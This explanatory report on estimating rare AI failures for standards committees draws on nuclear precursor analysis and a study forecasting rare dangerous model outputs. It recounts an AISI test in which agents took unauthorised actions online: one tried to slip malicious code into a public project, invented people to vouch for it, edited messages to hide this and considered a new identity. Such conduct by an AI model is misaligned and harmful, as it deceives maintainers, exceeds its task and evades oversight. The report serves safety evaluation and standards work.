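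It helps that American plants are legally required to report. In 2024 they filed 165 reports, of which NRC staff screened out 141 and analysed 24 (Hunter, 2025, *U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Accident Sequence Precursor Program 2024 Annual Report*). The staff also publish every precursor in a database, so outsiders can dispute an analysis. *Accident Precursor Analysis and Management* (National Academy of Engineering, 2004) explains that the programme's main aim is to evaluate the risk from all operating plants together, rather than from any single one. A standards committee needs a similar estimate, because its requirements also apply to everyone.

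### Forecasting rare behaviour in language models

AI developers can measure how close a language model came to failing without modeling how accidents unfold. The same query may produce 9,999 refusals and one dangerous answer, so a tester who samples one answer will probably record a pass. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) instead calculate how likely each query is to produce the dangerous answer, which they call its elicitation probability. They then use the highest probabilities in a small test to predict the highest in a much larger set of queries.

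Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one query in n exceeds. Jones and colleagues found that it tends to follow

−ln Q(n) = C × n^(−k),

where C and k are constants that they estimate from the ten riskiest queries in the test. The formula comes from extreme value theory, which hydrologists also use to estimate the height of rare floods.

Suppose the riskiest query in 100 produces a dangerous answer once in a million attempts, and the riskiest in 1,000 does so once in 10,000 attempts. The base-10 logarithm of the number of attempts has fallen by a third, from six to four. If it keeps falling by a third with every tenfold increase in the number of queries, the riskiest query in 10,000 will produce a dangerous answer about once in 460 attempts, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer could see no dangerous answers in 1,000 queries and still have good reason to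 expect some after release.

To test the method, Jones and colleagues had an AI model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the probability for the riskiest query among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true probability 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

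On average, however, the forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50, so some must have missed by a factor of thousands. These large misses were mostly for tiny probabilities. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is the more dangerous error because it falsely reassures the developer. A simpler method, which fitted a standard curve to all the queries instead of only the riskiest, was too low 72% of the time.

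In most of these tests, the researchers measured the probability of one exact sentence because this takes little computation, but a model could give the same dangerous information in many other words. In a smaller and more realistic test, they repeatedly sampled whole answers and looked for a key term. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted when the riskiest query would produce that term in more than half of its answers.

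The researchers also gave a model 100,000 different sets of instructions, such as to act as a sales or medical assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecasts were off by 5 percentage points on average, but by 14 on the questions where the small test had shown no problem, which is where a developer needs a forecast. A model may also act differently as an agent than its multiple-choice answers suggest.

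The method has passed a harder check than most AI tests have, because the researchers compared its predictions with results. But they used a small artificial set of queries to predict results on a larger set from the same source. They did not test whether the predictions hold when users change their behaviour or attackers adapt to the model. If the small set lacks the kind of query that turns out to be dangerous, its ten riskiest queries contain no information about that kind. Deployed models also answer billions of queries, far more than the largest set in the study. Most of the researchers work for Anthropic and tested its models, so a test by outsiders on other models would be valuable.

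Jones and colleagues suggest applying the method to real queries after release, which would make it less vulnerable to changes in use. Checking the forecasts against random samples of real use over a few releases would show standards writers how far to trust the forecasts.

### What 10 runs out of 122 can establish

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, gave seven models a cybersecurity challenge on simulated networks. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes 122 runs. In 10 of them, an agent took unauthorised actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

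The observed rate is 10/122, or 8.2%. If the runs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 4% to 15%. The overall figure also hides large differences between models:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unauthorised actions | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 10–36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 0.1–15% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0–7% |

The last interval uses the zero-failure limit, 3/44. It overlaps with the interval for GPT-5.6 Sol, so these runs can't show that the other five models are safer.

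Even these intervals are too narrow, because the runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and instructions on a public website, and later agents found and used them. Most of the 19 unauthorised actions came from a single sustained effort. The 10 runs therefore contain less information than 10 separate failures would.

Even a perfect interval would apply only to the conditions of this test. AISI had given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. The task was hard, and in some runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not succeed without going beyond its task. Nobody had told the agents not to deceive people. Willison (2026), a software developer, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" under these conditions, although AISI had not expected anything so severe. It is also unclear to what extent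 the agents understood that the people were real.

The 8.2% figure from these cybersecurity tests is not a guide to ordinary use, because a chatbot asked to plan a holiday has neither the same motive nor the same opportunities. The rate in ordinary use could be thousands of times lower, and a developer would need a random sample of ordinary sessions to estimate it. However, the test runs are direct evidence for a committee that writes rules for cybersecurity tests. One such attack is enough to justify monitoring these tests while they run, which AISI has decided to do.

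### Whether AI accident models are good enough

An analyst could try to treat AISI's worst case as a precursor. She would start from the malicious submission and estimate the chances that the maintainer would approve it, that people would install the software, and that the code would then do serious damage. If those chances were 5%, 50% and 10%, the probability of serious damage would be 0.25%.

All three figures are guesses. The chance of approval could as easily be 1% or 30%, and that difference alone changes the answer thirtyfold. Nuclear analysts can use tests and maintenance records from many similar pumps to estimate how often a pump fails. AISI could say that the margin between failure and success was narrow in several cases, but it had no comparable records for calculating that margin.

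When someone objected in public, the agent edited its earlier messages to look harmless and considered starting again under a new name. Unlike a pump, an agent can try another way after an operator stops it, so an accident model for agents would have to include repeated attempts. A barrier that stops 95% of single attempts stops only about 60% of agents that try ten times, even if each attempt is independent.

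AI accident models are not good enough to produce probabilities that a standard could use as limits. They could already help in a narrower setting, such as a closed test environment where engineers know every barrier and can test each one. A developer could replay an agent's recorded escape route against the network controls a thousand times, or plant fake incidents to learn how often the staff on duty notice them. These measurements would replace some of the guesses in the models.

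Complete reporting will take longer, because developers report near misses voluntarily and can interpret the US definition differently. For now, standards writers should ask for each report to list the barriers that failed, the barriers that held, and whether the last barrier to hold was a technical control or an alert person. A committee could use this list to rank near misses without assigning probabilities. If only one maintainer's suspicion stopped an attack, the committee should require another barrier without waiting for an estimate of how likely the attack was to succeed.
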